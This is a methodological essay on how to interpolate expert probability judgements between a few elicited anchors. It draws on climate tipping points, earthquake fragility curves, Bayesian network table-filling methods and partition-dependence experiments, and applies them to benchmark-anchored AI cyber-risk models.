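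A straight line is easier to defend here than on a benchmark, because warming is a physical quantity with a natural scale. The step from 2 to 3 °C is the same size as the step from 4 to 5 °C, whereas adding tasks to a benchmark can change the spacing of its scores. Estimates from the Cybench workshop also changed greatly when the axis switched from minutes to ranks. An elicitor who wants a midpoint can ask about 3.5 °C. Still, equal steps in temperature do not necessarily melt equal amounts of ice. Studies also measure warming from different starting points. Kriegler and colleagues measured it from 2000, when the planet was already about 0.6 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Their middle band therefore runs from about 2.6 to 4.6 °C on the scale that Bamber and colleagues used, entirely between the two anchors in Bamber's study.

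### A threshold between the anchors

Some parts of the climate may not respond gradually. According to the IPCC (2007), climate records and models show that the Atlantic circulation can change abruptly once the forces acting on it cross a threshold, and that it doesn't return by the same path. East Antarctica may behave similarly. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, conclude from the elicitation that the flow of its ice plays a significant role only in the 22nd century and only at high temperatures. This fits the 2019 figures for 2200, in which the median for East Antarctica rises only from 2 cm at the lower anchor to 6 cm at the higher, while the 95th percentile rises from 34 cm to 398 cm.

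Two anchors can show that experts expect something to change between 2 and 5 °C, but not where. If an event happens whenever warming passes a threshold, then

P(event at temperature T) = P(threshold ≤ T).

An expert who answers 10% at 2 °C and 70% at 5 °C puts a 60% probability on a threshold somewhere in between. These two answers don't show whether the expert has 2.5 °C or 4.5 °C in mind, which would matter a great deal to a government choosing between a 3 °C and a 4 °C future. Curves like those Zickfeld and colleagues collected contain this information. For example, an expert whose probability rises mostly between 3 and 4 °C thinks the threshold probably lies there.

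Interpolating amounts of ice can also misrepresent an expert's uncertainty. Suppose an expert believes that an ice sheet will add nothing to sea level by 2200 if warming stays below some threshold, and 4 metres if it goes above. The expert considers every threshold between 2 and 5 °C equally likely, so the answers are zero at 2 °C and 4 metres at 5 °C, both with certainty. At 3 °C, the expert would give a one-in-three chance of 4 metres and a two-in-three chance of nothing, or 1.33 metres on average. Linear interpolation between paired samples gives 1.33 metres in every sample, which matches the expert's average but is an amount the expert considers impossible.

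The straight line would badly mislead anyone who plans for the worst 5% of cases. In this example, the expert's 95th percentile is 4 metres at any temperature above 2.15 °C, because the chance of having crossed the threshold is then more than 5%. The straight line doesn't reach 4 metres until 5 °C. Giving one third of the weight to the 5 °C distribution and two thirds to the 2 °C distribution, instead of drawing lines between samples, would reproduce the expert's belief at 3 °C exactly. But that works only because the expert considers all the thresholds equally likely, which can't be inferred from the answers at 2 and 5 °C.

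Both large studies also limited their questions about how one change affects another. Bamber and colleagues asked how strongly the ice processes move together only for 5 °C in 2100, and applied the answers to every other date and to the 2 °C scenario. Kriegler and colleagues asked for a single range, covering all levels of warming, for how much one upheaval alters the probability of the next. If ice processes reinforce one another mainly after a threshold, the 2 °C estimates include links that apply mainly at higher warming. The effect is probably modest, since including these links raised the ice-loss estimates by only about 15%, but drawing a straight line between the anchors would extend it to every scenario in between.

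## Earthquake damage curves built from expert judgement

Earthquake engineers have a standard formula for filling the gaps between a few answers. A fragility curve gives the probability that a building of some type reaches a stated level of damage, or a worse one, at each strength of shaking. Engineers often measure shaking in multiples of g, the acceleration of a falling object. The usual formula is

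P = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β),

where x is the shaking and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The median θ is the shaking at which half of the buildings reach the damage level. The spread β sets how gradually the probability rises. If β is small, nearly all buildings of the type fail at about the same shaking.

### Two answers and a whole curve

The formula has two unknown numbers, so two answers fix it. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of a certain type of old brick building would collapse at 0.6 g and 50% at 1.2 g. The second answer is the median. The lowest 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the centre, so the first answer gives

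ln(0.6/1.2)/β = −1.28, and therefore β = 0.693/1.28 = 0.54.

The curve gives a probability of 90% at 2.4 g, although nobody asked the expert about shaking that strong. The formula is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so if halving the shaking from 1.2 g lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, doubling it must raise the probability to 90%. An expert who believes that no such building would survive 2.4 g has no opportunity to correct this figure.

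At the low end, the curve gives 0.5% at 0.3 g. Suppose we instead draw a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis, like those fitted earlier to the workshop's answers, through the same two points. It also gives 90% at 2.4 g, but it gives 1.2% at 0.3 g, more than twice as much. Between the two points the expert gave, the curves differ by only about a percentage point, so the expert's answers give no reason to prefer either one.

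*Creating Fragility Functions for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, by Porter, Kennedy and Bachman, treats expert opinion as one source of evidence among several and sets out different procedures for different kinds of evidence. In the best case, engineers know the load at which each test specimen failed. In a weaker case, they know only what load each specimen bore and which ones failed.

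### Seven intensities for each type of building

In 1982 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency hired the Applied Technology Council, an engineering organisation, to help estimate what a major earthquake would cost California. The literature lacked the necessary damage data, so the council's *Earthquake Damage Evaluation Data for California* (1985), known as ATC-13, relies on the judgement of 13 senior specialists and 58 others. It covers 78 types of structure, including houses, bridges, pipelines and tanks.

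The experts judged damage at seven levels of the Modified Mercalli scale, from VI to XII. The scale rates shaking by its effects, including effects on buildings, so it partly measures what the experts had to predict. For each type of building, they gave a low, a best and a high estimate of the damage factor at each level. The damage factor is the repair cost as a share of the replacement cost. For low wooden houses, the combined best estimate was 0.8% at VI, 4.7% at VIII, 19.8% at X and 37.3% at XII.

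The experts used a version of the Delphi method. Jaiswal, Aspinall and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Expert Judgment Elicitation to Estimate Seismic Vulnerability*, explain that the experts also rated their own experience and confidence from 0 to 10, and that answers from experts with higher ratings were given more weight. Nobody tested whether the confident experts were more accurate. The experts' low and high estimates may also be too close together. Jaiswal and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people's 90% ranges contained the true value only 40% to 60% of the time.

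ATC-13 has an answer at every whole step of the scale, so it leaves much smaller gaps than the AI studies do. Its users have to extrapolate in another way, though, because its estimates describe standard construction and must be adjusted for better or worse buildings. For a wooden house built before 1940, users take the damage expected two intensities higher. At VIII, such a house gets the estimate for X, which raises its expected damage from 4.7% to 19.8%. At XI, it would need an estimate for XIII, which does not exist.

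Anagnos, Rojahn and Kiremidjian (1995), in *NCEER-ATC Joint Study on Fragility of Buildings*, turned the answers into fragility curves for the 40 building types. At each intensity, they fitted a beta distribution to the three estimates and calculated the probability that damage would reach a threshold such as 30% or 60%. For each threshold, they then fitted the standard formula through the seven probabilities. For two of the building types, the experts' answers implied that damage became less likely to reach some thresholds as shaking got stronger. The fitting removed these dips, because the formula can only rise with intensity.

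The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the intensity number, so the step from VI to VII is nearly twice as wide as the step from XI to XII, for no physical reason. The difficulty rankings in the AI studies have the same weakness.

Some of the fitted numbers almost certainly do not come from the experts. For the 99% threshold, which means near-total destruction, the first ten building types all have a spread of 0.15 and a median close to intensity 17, five steps above the top of the scale at XII. Wooden houses and tall concrete towers therefore have the same chance of near-total destruction at XII, about 1%. The experts probably put almost no probability on such damage, which would leave the fit determined by its starting values.

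### Curves that cross

Engineers usually need several curves for each building type, one for each level of damage. A building with at least 60% damage also has at least 30% damage, so the 60% curve should never be above the 30% curve. But any two curves with different spreads cross somewhere.

For wooden houses, the curves that Anagnos and colleagues fitted for damage of at least 30% and at least 60% cross at an intensity of about 9.2. At intensity VIII, the formula gives a chance of about one in 40,000 for damage of at least 60%, but less than one in ten million for damage of at least 30%. The higher damage level cannot be the more likely one, but the error is harmless because both probabilities are tiny. For light metal buildings, the curves for 60% and 99% are identical, so the model implies that damage never falls between those two levels.

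Crossing can cause larger errors when few answers determine the curves. Suppose the expert on brick buildings also says that 20% would suffer heavy damage or worse at 0.6 g, and 50% at 0.75 g. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones, because heavy damage is more likely than collapse at every level the expert considered. But the new curve has a spread of only 0.27 and crosses the collapse curve at 0.48 g. At 0.3 g, the model gives a 0.5% chance of collapse but only a 0.03% chance of heavy damage or worse.

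Giving both curves the same spread keeps them from crossing, but they can then no longer pass through all four answers. An elicitor can also ask how likely a heavily damaged building is to collapse and multiply that probability by the chance of heavy damage, as the SaferAI models multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The product can't exceed the chance of heavy damage, but the expert has to judge a conditional probability at each level of shaking, and the modeller has to estimate the values in between for that curve too.

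### Why weak shaking matters most

Baker (2015) notes that engineers can combine a fragility curve with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly rate at which shaking at a site exceeds each strength. They multiply the chance of collapse at each strength by how often shaking of that strength occurs and add up the results. If the rate of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−k, the total is

yearly rate of collapse = H(θ) × e^(k²β²/2),

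where H(θ) is the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds the median.

Suppose shaking above 0.6 g occurs once in 500 years on average, and each doubling of strength makes shaking eight times rarer. Then k is 3, and shaking above 1.2 g occurs once in 4,000 years. With the expert's spread of 0.54, the rate of collapse is 3.7 times that rate, or once in about 1,070 years.

About 81% of this risk comes from shaking below the median of 1.2 g, and 42% from shaking below 0.6 g, the weakest level the expert considered. Stronger shaking destroys more buildings but is so rare that it contributes less. Even if every building collapsed above 1.2 g, the yearly rate would rise by only 8%. If the expert had estimated a 5% chance of collapse at 0.6 g instead of 10%, the yearly rate would be 40% lower.

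This makes the choice of β important, and engineers often set it by convention. A fixed spread saves a question, because one answer is then enough to place the curve. If the modeller uses 0.4 for the brick buildings, the result depends on which of the expert's two answers the curve keeps:

| Curve | Median | Chance of collapse at 0.3 g | Average time between collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers, β = 0.54 | 1.2 g | 0.5% | 1,070 years |
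| β = 0.4, keeping 50% at 1.2 g | 1.2 g | 0.03% | 1,950 years |
| β = 0.4, keeping 10% at 0.6 g | 1.0 g | 0.13% | 1,130 years |

Keeping the median nearly halves the estimated risk, while keeping the answer for weaker shaking hardly changes it. An elicitor who can ask only one question should therefore ask about weaker shaking, at least when estimating yearly risk. The drawback is that the probabilities there are small, and people find small probabilities hard to judge.

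The AI studies could face a similar problem. If most criminals use cheap or outdated systems, much of the harm will come from systems that reach only the easier anchors, even though the experts expect the most uplift from those that reach the hardest ones.

### Expert curves and real damage

The Loma Prieta earthquake struck northern California in 1989, four years after ATC-13 appeared. The engineering firm Rutherford and Chekene later collected usable records for 2,356 unreinforced masonry buildings in nine cities. Anagnos and colleagues compared these records with the experts' distributions and found that the experts had overestimated the damage.

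At intensity VI, ATC-13 gives about a 50% chance that damage to a masonry building is at most 5% of its value. In the records, about 90% of the buildings had damage that low. Of the 592 buildings at this intensity, 409 had no damage at all, whereas ATC-13 implies that almost every building would have some. Part of this mismatch comes from the beta distribution rather than the experts, because a beta distribution gives no probability to exactly zero damage.

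The gap was wider at intensity IX. ATC-13 predicts mostly heavy or major damage (repairs costing 30% to 100% of the building's value), but many buildings had only light or moderate damage. However, that group had only 27 buildings, and all the records come from one earthquake. Anagnos and colleagues add that many San Francisco owners may have braced their parapets to comply with a local law, and the database still lists those buildings as unstrengthened.

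The error at intensity VI matters more for yearly risk, because such shaking is much more common. Despite such errors, consultants were still applying the estimates to individual California buildings 17 years after they appeared, and the Applied Technology Council's *Commentary on the Use of ATC-13 Earthquake Damage Evaluation Data* (2002) gives them guidance.

Few other comparisons were possible. Anagnos and colleagues reviewed twelve reports and databases on damage, most of which did not record the type of building, the strength of shaking or the number of undamaged buildings. One list covered the 376 San Francisco buildings that inspectors red-tagged after the earthquake, but nobody can calculate a probability of damage from it without the number of similar buildings that got no tag. A promising database on masonry buildings in the 1987 Whittier Narrows earthquake seems to have been lost.

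Where records are missing, engineers can still test the experts. Jaiswal and colleagues criticise the method behind ATC-13 because people may move towards the views of supposed leading experts instead of the best arguments. They prefer to weight experts by their answers to test questions, as Bamber and colleagues did for ice sheets. In a study of a brain disease that spreads through blood transfusions, weighting ten experts this way instead of equally lowered their combined best estimate of the incubation period from 9 years to 4.6.

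*Estimating structural collapse fragility of generic building typologies using expert judgment* (2014) describes the first use of this approach for collapse curves, at a workshop with a dozen earthquake engineers from around the world. Test questions show how well people judge uncertain quantities in their field, but not whether the curve that joins their answers has the right shape.

Records of real collapses can correct the curve. Jaiswal and Wald, in *Developing empirical collapse fragility functions for global building types*, fit a beta distribution to several experts' estimates at each intensity and then update it with observed collapse rates. Suppose the experts' estimates for intensity IX average 20%, and their spread gives them the same weight as a survey of ten buildings in which two collapsed. If a real survey then finds that eight of 100 buildings collapsed at that intensity,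 the new estimate is (2 + 8)/(10 + 100), or about 9%.

Updating each intensity separately can make buildings seem safer in stronger shaking. If the experts' average for VIII was 10% and no survey covers that intensity, the estimate stays at 10%, even if the survey at IX has lowered the estimate there to slightly below 10%. Fitting one rising curve to all the intensities together would prevent this, and the survey at IX would then also lower the estimate for VIII. The experts' opinions would enter the fit as imaginary buildings, much like the imaginary trials in the method that Polson and Sokolov describe.

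## Filling Bayesian network tables from a few elicited rows

A fragility curve works because the probability depends on one quantity, the strength of shaking. A node in a Bayesian network usually depends on several quantities, and its table needs a probability for every combination of their states. If the success of an attack depends on three factors with five states each, an expert has to give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 probabilities. A fourth factor with five states raises the number to 625.

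Human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely the operators of nuclear plants and similar systems are to make mistakes, can require very large probability tables. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014), in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, modelled eight influences on whether operators take a harmful action in an emergency. Connecting all eight directly to the outcome would have required 1,296 probability distributions. They grouped six of the influences under two intermediate nodes, which cut the total to 94. This grouping assumes that the influences in each group affect the outcome only through their combined effect.

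Modellers can also reduce the number of states. In a British study of pollinating insects, the organisers planned more than two states for each influence but kept only two so that the ten experts could finish, and the elicitation still took two days.

The third option is to ask experts about some rows of the table, where each row is one combination of states, and calculate the rest. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) review many ways of doing this in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*.

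### One table filled in three ways

*Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) took two tables that experts had filled completely, hid most of the answers, and tested how well a formula recovered them. For one table, five experts estimated how many of 100 households in the Australian state of Victoria would have high, marginal, low or very low food security, depending on physical access to food, its availability, and income.

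The table compares the experts' average for the highest category, in percent, with the results of three filling methods. "Asked" marks the rows that a method takes from the experts. Barons and colleagues published the results for InterBeta with equal weights, and the other results are calculated from the same answers.

| Access | Availability | Income | Experts | Cain | Functional interpolation | InterBeta, equal weights | InterBeta, income ten times as important |
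|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | high | 93 | asked | asked | asked | asked |
| good | good | moderate | 42 | asked | 36 | 66 | 39 |
| good | good | low | 22 | asked | asked | 46 | 16 |
| good | poor | high | 87 | asked | asked | 46 | 80 |
| good | poor | moderate | 35 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| good | poor | low | 22 | 21 | asked | 23 | 14 |
| poor | good | high | 84 | asked | asked | 46 | 80 |
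| poor | good | moderate | 58 | 39 | 35 | 32 | 32 |
| poor | good | low | 26 | 21 | asked | 23 | 14 |
| poor | poor | high | 75 | 79 | asked | 23 | 66 |
| poor | poor | moderate | 46 | 37 | 23 | 16 | 28 |
| poor | poor | low | 13 | asked | asked | asked | asked |

Cain's calculator, which dates from 2001 and comes from natural resource management, asks for the best row, the worst row, and every row in which one factor has left its best state. It then works out how much of the gap between worst and best each change preserves. Poor access lowers the share from 93% to 84%, so it preserves (84 − 13)/(93 − 13), or 89%, of the gap. Moderate income preserves (42 − 13)/(93 − 13), or 36%. For a household with both, the method multiplies the two:

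13% + 80% × 0.89 × 0.36 = 39%.

The experts said 58%. The method assumes that changing one factor closes the same proportion of the remaining gap, whatever the values of the other factors.

Functional interpolation needs an elicited row for every combination of best and worst states, here eight rows. It fits a standard distribution, originally the normal, to each row and moves the distribution's mean and spread in equal steps between the rows. The four food-security categories are numbered from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. With good access and availability, the fitted distribution has a mean of 4.07 and a spread of 0.42 at high income, and a mean of 2.55 and a spread of 1.10 at low income. Moderate income gets the values halfway between, 3.31 and 0.76, which put 36% of households in the top category. Averaging the two rows directly would put 58% there and give a distribution with two peaks,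 one for high-income households and one for low-income ones.

InterBeta, a tool from the Australian company Bayesian Intelligence, needs only the best and worst rows in its simplest version. It fits a beta distribution to each, with parameters α and β, and gives every other row a weight W between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The parameters for that row are then

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst), and likewise for β.

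If all factors count equally, a household with poor access (0), good availability (1) and moderate income (0.5) gets W = (0 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. Equal weighting does badly on rich households with poor access and availability, giving 23% where the experts said 75%, because income gets only a third of the weight. If an expert also says that each of the other factors is a tenth as important as income, W for that row rises from 0.33 to 0.83 and the estimate rises to 66%.

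### Order and equal steps

All three methods need the states of each factor ordered from worst to best, but even in a table this simple, the experts' answers don't always follow that order. Among households with moderate incomes and good availability, four of the five experts expected more food security when physical access was poor than when it was good. This is hard to explain, and they may have misread the question, but none of the filled columns reproduces the reversal.

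Functional interpolation and the simple versions of InterBeta also assume equal steps between states, so they put moderate income halfway between low and high. One expert disagreed, expecting high food security for 97% of high-income households, 85% of moderate-income ones and 20% of low-income ones when access and availability were good. The other four put the moderate-income figure at 50% or less. A version of InterBeta that gives each state its own weight improved the fit for this one expert more than for any of the others. Cain's calculator doesn't need the assumption because experts give an estimate for every state at least once, with the other factors at their best.

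Equal steps would be a doubtful assumption for the cyber models because the human experts' Cybench anchors are unevenly spaced in the difficulty ranking. InterBeta's default weights for five states are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whereas spacing by rank would give 0, 0.23, 0.60, 0.89 and 1. A modeller would have to choose one of these sets or ask the experts for weights.

### Factors that matter only in combination

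*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) compares five filling methods for human reliability analysis: Cain's calculator, functional interpolation, Fenton's method, Røed's method, and a method described in *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Wisse, 2008). In the last of these, the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of factors.

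In their slides *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, the same team (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2015) described two patterns they wanted a table to express. A bad control panel makes errors likely regardless of the other factors, and a complex task combined with time pressure always makes errors likely. The table had 36 rows, one for each combination of three levels of complexity, three of time pressure and four of panel quality.

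Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that the methods have trouble with factors that depend on one another, and with tables in which experts are surer about some rows than others. Functional interpolation had the least trouble. Experts judge every combination of the factors' extreme states directly, and the method interpolates the spread as well as the mean, so a row between a confident answer and an uncertain one gets an intermediate spread. But each extra factor doubles the number of rows experts must judge, from eight for three factors to 1,024 for ten. With two states per factor, as in the insect study, those rows are the whole table, so the method doesn't reduce the number of judgments.

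An invented example shows how Cain's calculator can go wrong. Suppose a control room has a clear display, a written procedure and a second operator. The team handles an emergency correctly 95% of the time with all three safeguards or any two, 30% of the time with only one, and 10% with none. The calculator uses the expert's probabilities only for all three safeguards, for the loss of each one alone, and for none. Losing any one safeguard doesn't lower the probability, so the calculator treats the loss of a second as harmless too. It therefore estimates 95% for a team with one safeguard left, where the expert would have said 30%.

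The slides' warning that "anything goes within the anchors" also applies to functional interpolation. Its eight questions all concern high or low income, so they would miss any special effect of moderate income combined with poor access.

### How close the filled tables came

Barons and colleagues measured the average share of households that a filled table puts in the wrong category. For the averaged answers on food security, InterBeta with only the best and worst rows misplaced 23 households in 100. Adding weights for the three factors lowered that to 11, and adding weights for each state lowered it to 9. Setting a weight for every row, which is nearly as much work as filling the table, lowered it to 7. They conclude that the factor weights are worth the extra questions but the state weights mostly aren't.

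On the insect table, which has three factors with two states each, Cain's calculator was off by 1.5 percentage points on average and InterBeta with factor weights by 3.7. But experts had to supply five of the eight rows for the calculator, so it estimated only three, with errors of three to five points. Using the calculator reduced the experts' work by about a third.

The InterBeta results are probably too optimistic. Barons and colleagues had a computer search for the weights that best reproduced the complete table, rather than asking anyone for them. This treats experts as if they could describe their own thinking perfectly. One of the three researchers also works for the company behind the tool.

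Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, used the same kind of search on 34 complete tables, 18 from the two earlier studies and 16 from a study on polar bears. Their largest table, on sea ice, has 72 rows and four outcomes, or 288 probabilities. InterBeta with factor weights rebuilt it from 11 numbers and gave the same most likely outcome as the original in 76% of the rows. Functional interpolation used 32 numbers and matched the original's most likely outcome in 61% to 71% of the rows, depending on the distribution.

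Blomaard and colleagues recommend InterBeta with factor weights as the best balance between accuracy and effort. In their appendix, however, functional interpolation was more accurate, which fits the verdict of Mkrtchyan and colleagues. With beta distributions, it came closer to the original than InterBeta with factor weights in 13 of the 16 polar bear tables, and sea ice was one of the three exceptions. Blomaard and colleagues also count a probability and a weight as equal effort, although an expert may find it much harder to say how important a factor is than how likely an outcome is.

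Surprisingly, asking for an extra row in the middle of the table, with every factor in an intermediate state, made InterBeta with factor weights fit worse in 14 of the 16 polar bear tables. The filled tables still usually matched the originals on the most likely outcome, about as often as before. The extra row therefore probably made the estimates overconfident rather than shifting them towards the wrong outcome, and the measure of fit penalises overconfidence heavily. If so, the problem is how InterBeta interpolates through a third row, and asking about a middle row could still help with another method.

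### Two benchmarks and 25 combinations

In the cyber models, each risk factor depends on either Cybench or BountyBench. A system's skills on the two benchmarks combine only when the model multiplies the steps of an attack, so the model cannot represent a single step that depends on both skills. Murray and colleagues write in the method paper that a capability can look safe alone but become worrying when combined with another.

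If every factor depended on both benchmarks, five anchors on each would give 25 combinations per factor. The ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert would make 250 estimates per round instead of 50. At the pace Hemming and colleagues recommend, that would take 13 to 17 days.

The filling methods would shorten this a lot. For each factor, Cain's calculator would ask about ten combinations, functional interpolation about four, and InterBeta about two, plus the weights. But they could give very different tables. Imagine a step that succeeds 20% of the time with weak AI and 60% with strong AI, where "strong" means reaching at least the fourth anchor. Some experts may think that attackers need both skills, others that either is enough. Both groups would give 20% for a system at the third anchor on both benchmarks. The methods would fill that cell as follows, treating functional interpolation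 of a yes-or-no outcome as straight lines between the four corners:

| Method | Combinations asked about | Attackers need both skills | Either skill is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 25 | 20% | 20% |
| Cain | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Functional interpolation | 4 | 30% | 50% |
| InterBeta, equal weights | 2 | about 40% | about 40% |

Cain's calculator is exactly right for one group and 40 points too high for the other, because it varies each skill only while the other skill is at its best. InterBeta gives both groups the same table because they agree about the best and worst rows, but its formula can average the weights in different ways. Using the geometric mean gives a weight of zero to any row in which one factor is at its worst. Blomaard and colleagues call this a major drawback, but it would be correct for skills that are useless without each other.

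Fenton's method makes this more explicit, because the modeller chooses whether the outcome follows the average of the factors, mostly the lowest, or mostly the highest. Podofillini and colleagues used it to model operators' errors, letting the highest value dominate where one bad influence was enough to cause trouble. For the two benchmarks, an elicitor could ask whether the system's weaker skill holds an attacker back or the stronger one is enough to get by. Experts can probably answer that more easily than fill 25 cells, but somebody still has to choose the weights that determine how strong the effect is.

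An intermediate node could also cut the number of judgements from 250 to 75. Experts would assign each of the 25 combinations to one of five overall skill levels, and then estimate each of the ten factors at those levels. The drawback is that a system good at Cybench and bad at BountyBench would get the same overall level for every factor, including those that depend mostly on one of the two skills.

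Some of the 25 combinations may never occur. A system that solves nearly all of one benchmark and almost none of the other would be strange, and an expert may have little idea what else it could do. Functional interpolation depends on judgments about two such systems. Blomaard and colleagues propose ExtraBeta, a variant of InterBeta in which experts choose one good and one bad row that they feel able to judge. It worked about as well as the original when the two rows were far apart. For AI, the experts could choose an old system and a recent one, but estimates for anything more capable than the recent one would be extrapolations.

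The two lopsided combinations are still worth asking about, because the answers show how the expert thinks the skills combine. In the example, an expert who believes attackers need both skills answers 20% for each combination, and one who believes either skill is enough answers 60%. Asking about the four corners for all ten factors takes 40 estimates per round, fewer than the ransomware model needs now, but a formula has to fill in the other 21 combinations for each factor.

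## Experiments on how the choice of question points changes the answers

All of these filling methods, from drawing a curve through five tasks to calculating 21 cells of a table from its four corners, assume that an expert would have given the same probability for an anchor if the other anchors had been different. Psychologists have found many situations in which this kind of assumption fails. None of the experiments below used AI benchmarks, so their implications for anchors are predictions, which the AI studies can test only roughly.

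### Equal shares for every item on the list

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each case they consider, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. For example, the probability people give to Sunday being the hottest day of next week leans towards one half if they are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day, which has two answers, and towards one seventh if they are asked which day will be the hottest. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the experiments, with 603 participants according to the review platform Peer Community In. They found the bias in most of the scenarios, though it was weaker than in the original, and one of the four experiments gave no consistent support for it.

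Experts show this bias too. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies covering both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis had it. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust them too little. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) lists other professions in which researchers have observed the bias, including forecasters, lawyers, options traders, doctors and car mechanics. Having money at stake doesn't seem to remove it. Caltech describes a study of 6.3 million horse-race starts, by the economist Colin Camerer and others, in which bettors gave long shots a better chance when fewer horses were running.

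Anchors divide a scale into intervals in a similar way. If an expert thinks that AI starts to help criminals at some threshold of skill, the rise in harm probability between two neighbouring anchors reflects the chance that the threshold lies between them, as with the warming thresholds. Going by the experiments, these rises will tend towards equal size, however far apart the anchors are.

Suleymanov's model puts a number on the drift. If someone believes that the threshold lies in interval i with probability πᵢ, the probability they report is

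πᵢ^λ / (π₁^λ + π₂^λ + …).

With λ = 1 people report what they believe, and with λ = 0 every interval gets the same share. An expert with λ = 0.5 who sees a 20% chance that the threshold lies between two particular anchors, and an 80% chance that it lies elsewhere, reports 33% for that interval. If the elicitor adds an anchor in the middle, so that each half of the interval has a 10% chance, the expert reports 41% for the two halves together, so asking about that stretch of the scale in more detail makes it look more dangerous. SaferAI's last two Cybench anchors are only four places apart in the ranking, while the second and third are 13 apart, so the prediction is that experts put too much of the rise at the top and too little in the middle.

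As a first test, the table compares the distance between neighbouring tasks in the pilot workshop with the change in each group's average answer, in percentage points.

| Step | Places in the ranking | Minutes | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun to Network Tools | 10 | 35 | +13.7 | +2.0 |
| Network Tools to Unbreakable | 14 | 81 | −2.7 | +2.5 |
| Unbreakable to Just Another Pickle Jail | 5 | 121 | +19.3 | +3.0 |
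| Just Another Pickle Jail to Frog WAF | 1 | 86 | +13.3 | +5.0 |

Equal shares would mean steps of 3.1 points for group B, which is fairly close to what its two members wrote. Steps proportional to the ranking would be 4.2, 5.8, 2.1 and 0.4 points, which is far from their answers. Steps proportional to the solve times would be 1.4, 3.1, 4.7 and 3.3 points, which fit about as well as equal steps. We therefore can't tell from the data whether people followed the solve times or added a little each time. Group A's answers don't fit the prediction because they drop at Unbreakable, and neither do the later ransomware estimates that stayed flat and then jumped.

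Letting experts give a range does not remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, as the climate experts did for tipping points, and their answers still showed the equal-share bias.

### The easiest and the hardest task shown

A second group of experiments concerns ratings. According to Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, a person's rating of an item depends on its position among the other items shown. The rating is a weighted average of two things:

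rating = w × (how far the item lies along the range shown) + (1 − w) × (share of the items shown that lie below it).

These are the range effect and the frequency effect. When people judged the size of numbers drawn from nine different distributions, their ratings depended strongly on the distribution, in the way the formula predicts.

If probabilities behaved like ratings, the answer for the hardest anchor would depend on whether the elicitor had included anything harder. Frog WAF was the hardest task in the pilot, so its position on a scale from 0 to 1 was 1. Suppose the organisers had added Cybench's 24-hour task. If experts count each doubling of the solve time as an equal step, Frog WAF would then be 0.72 of the way along the range and harder than four of the five other tasks. If range and rank have equal weight, its position would be 0.76. Group A's average for Frog WAF would fall from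 72% to about 61%, although nothing about Frog WAF or the criminals had changed.

This probably overstates the effect, because a probability of 70% has a meaning outside the set of items, unlike a rating of 7 out of 10, and a specialist has other grounds for choosing it. The AI studies offer one piece of evidence against a strong range effect, which would make experts use about the same stretch of the probability scale for any set of five tasks. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply on BountyBench than on Cybench, although the two sets of estimates were for different risk factors.

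### One task at a time or all five together

The pilot's experts saw the tasks one after another, and the ransomware experts received all five descriptions at once. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) explains why this could matter. In one experiment, 294 students rated an imaginary applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 to 10, based on a score on a fictional exam. Each student saw only one score. Some knew only that higher was better, others learned that the average was 1,250, and others that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

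| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without any information, students gave an applicant with the best possible score only 0.7 points more than one with the worst. When students knew the range, the difference was 5.3 points. Students who knew the average mostly sorted applicants into those above it and those below it.

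For benchmark anchors, this predicts a flat curve if each expert sees one task and doesn't know where it stands in the benchmark, and a steeper curve if experts know the range or see all the tasks together. The difference should be smaller for security specialists, because they know far more about hacking tasks than the students knew about the exam.

It also predicts a jump around any reference point that the experts have in mind, which probably includes the limit of existing AI. In the pilot, group A's average rose by almost 14 points between the 7-minute task and the 42-minute task, which fall on either side of the models' limit of about 32 minutes. This fits the prediction, but group A's largest jump came later, between Unbreakable and Just Another Pickle Jail, and group B's average hardly changed at the limit.

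People also weigh features differently when they see options together. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people named a salary for one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the language the job required and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both offered more to the programmer with 70 programs ($33,200 against $31,200). People who saw only one offered more to the programmer with better grades ($32,700 against $26,800), because a grade average is easier to judge on its own than a number of programs.

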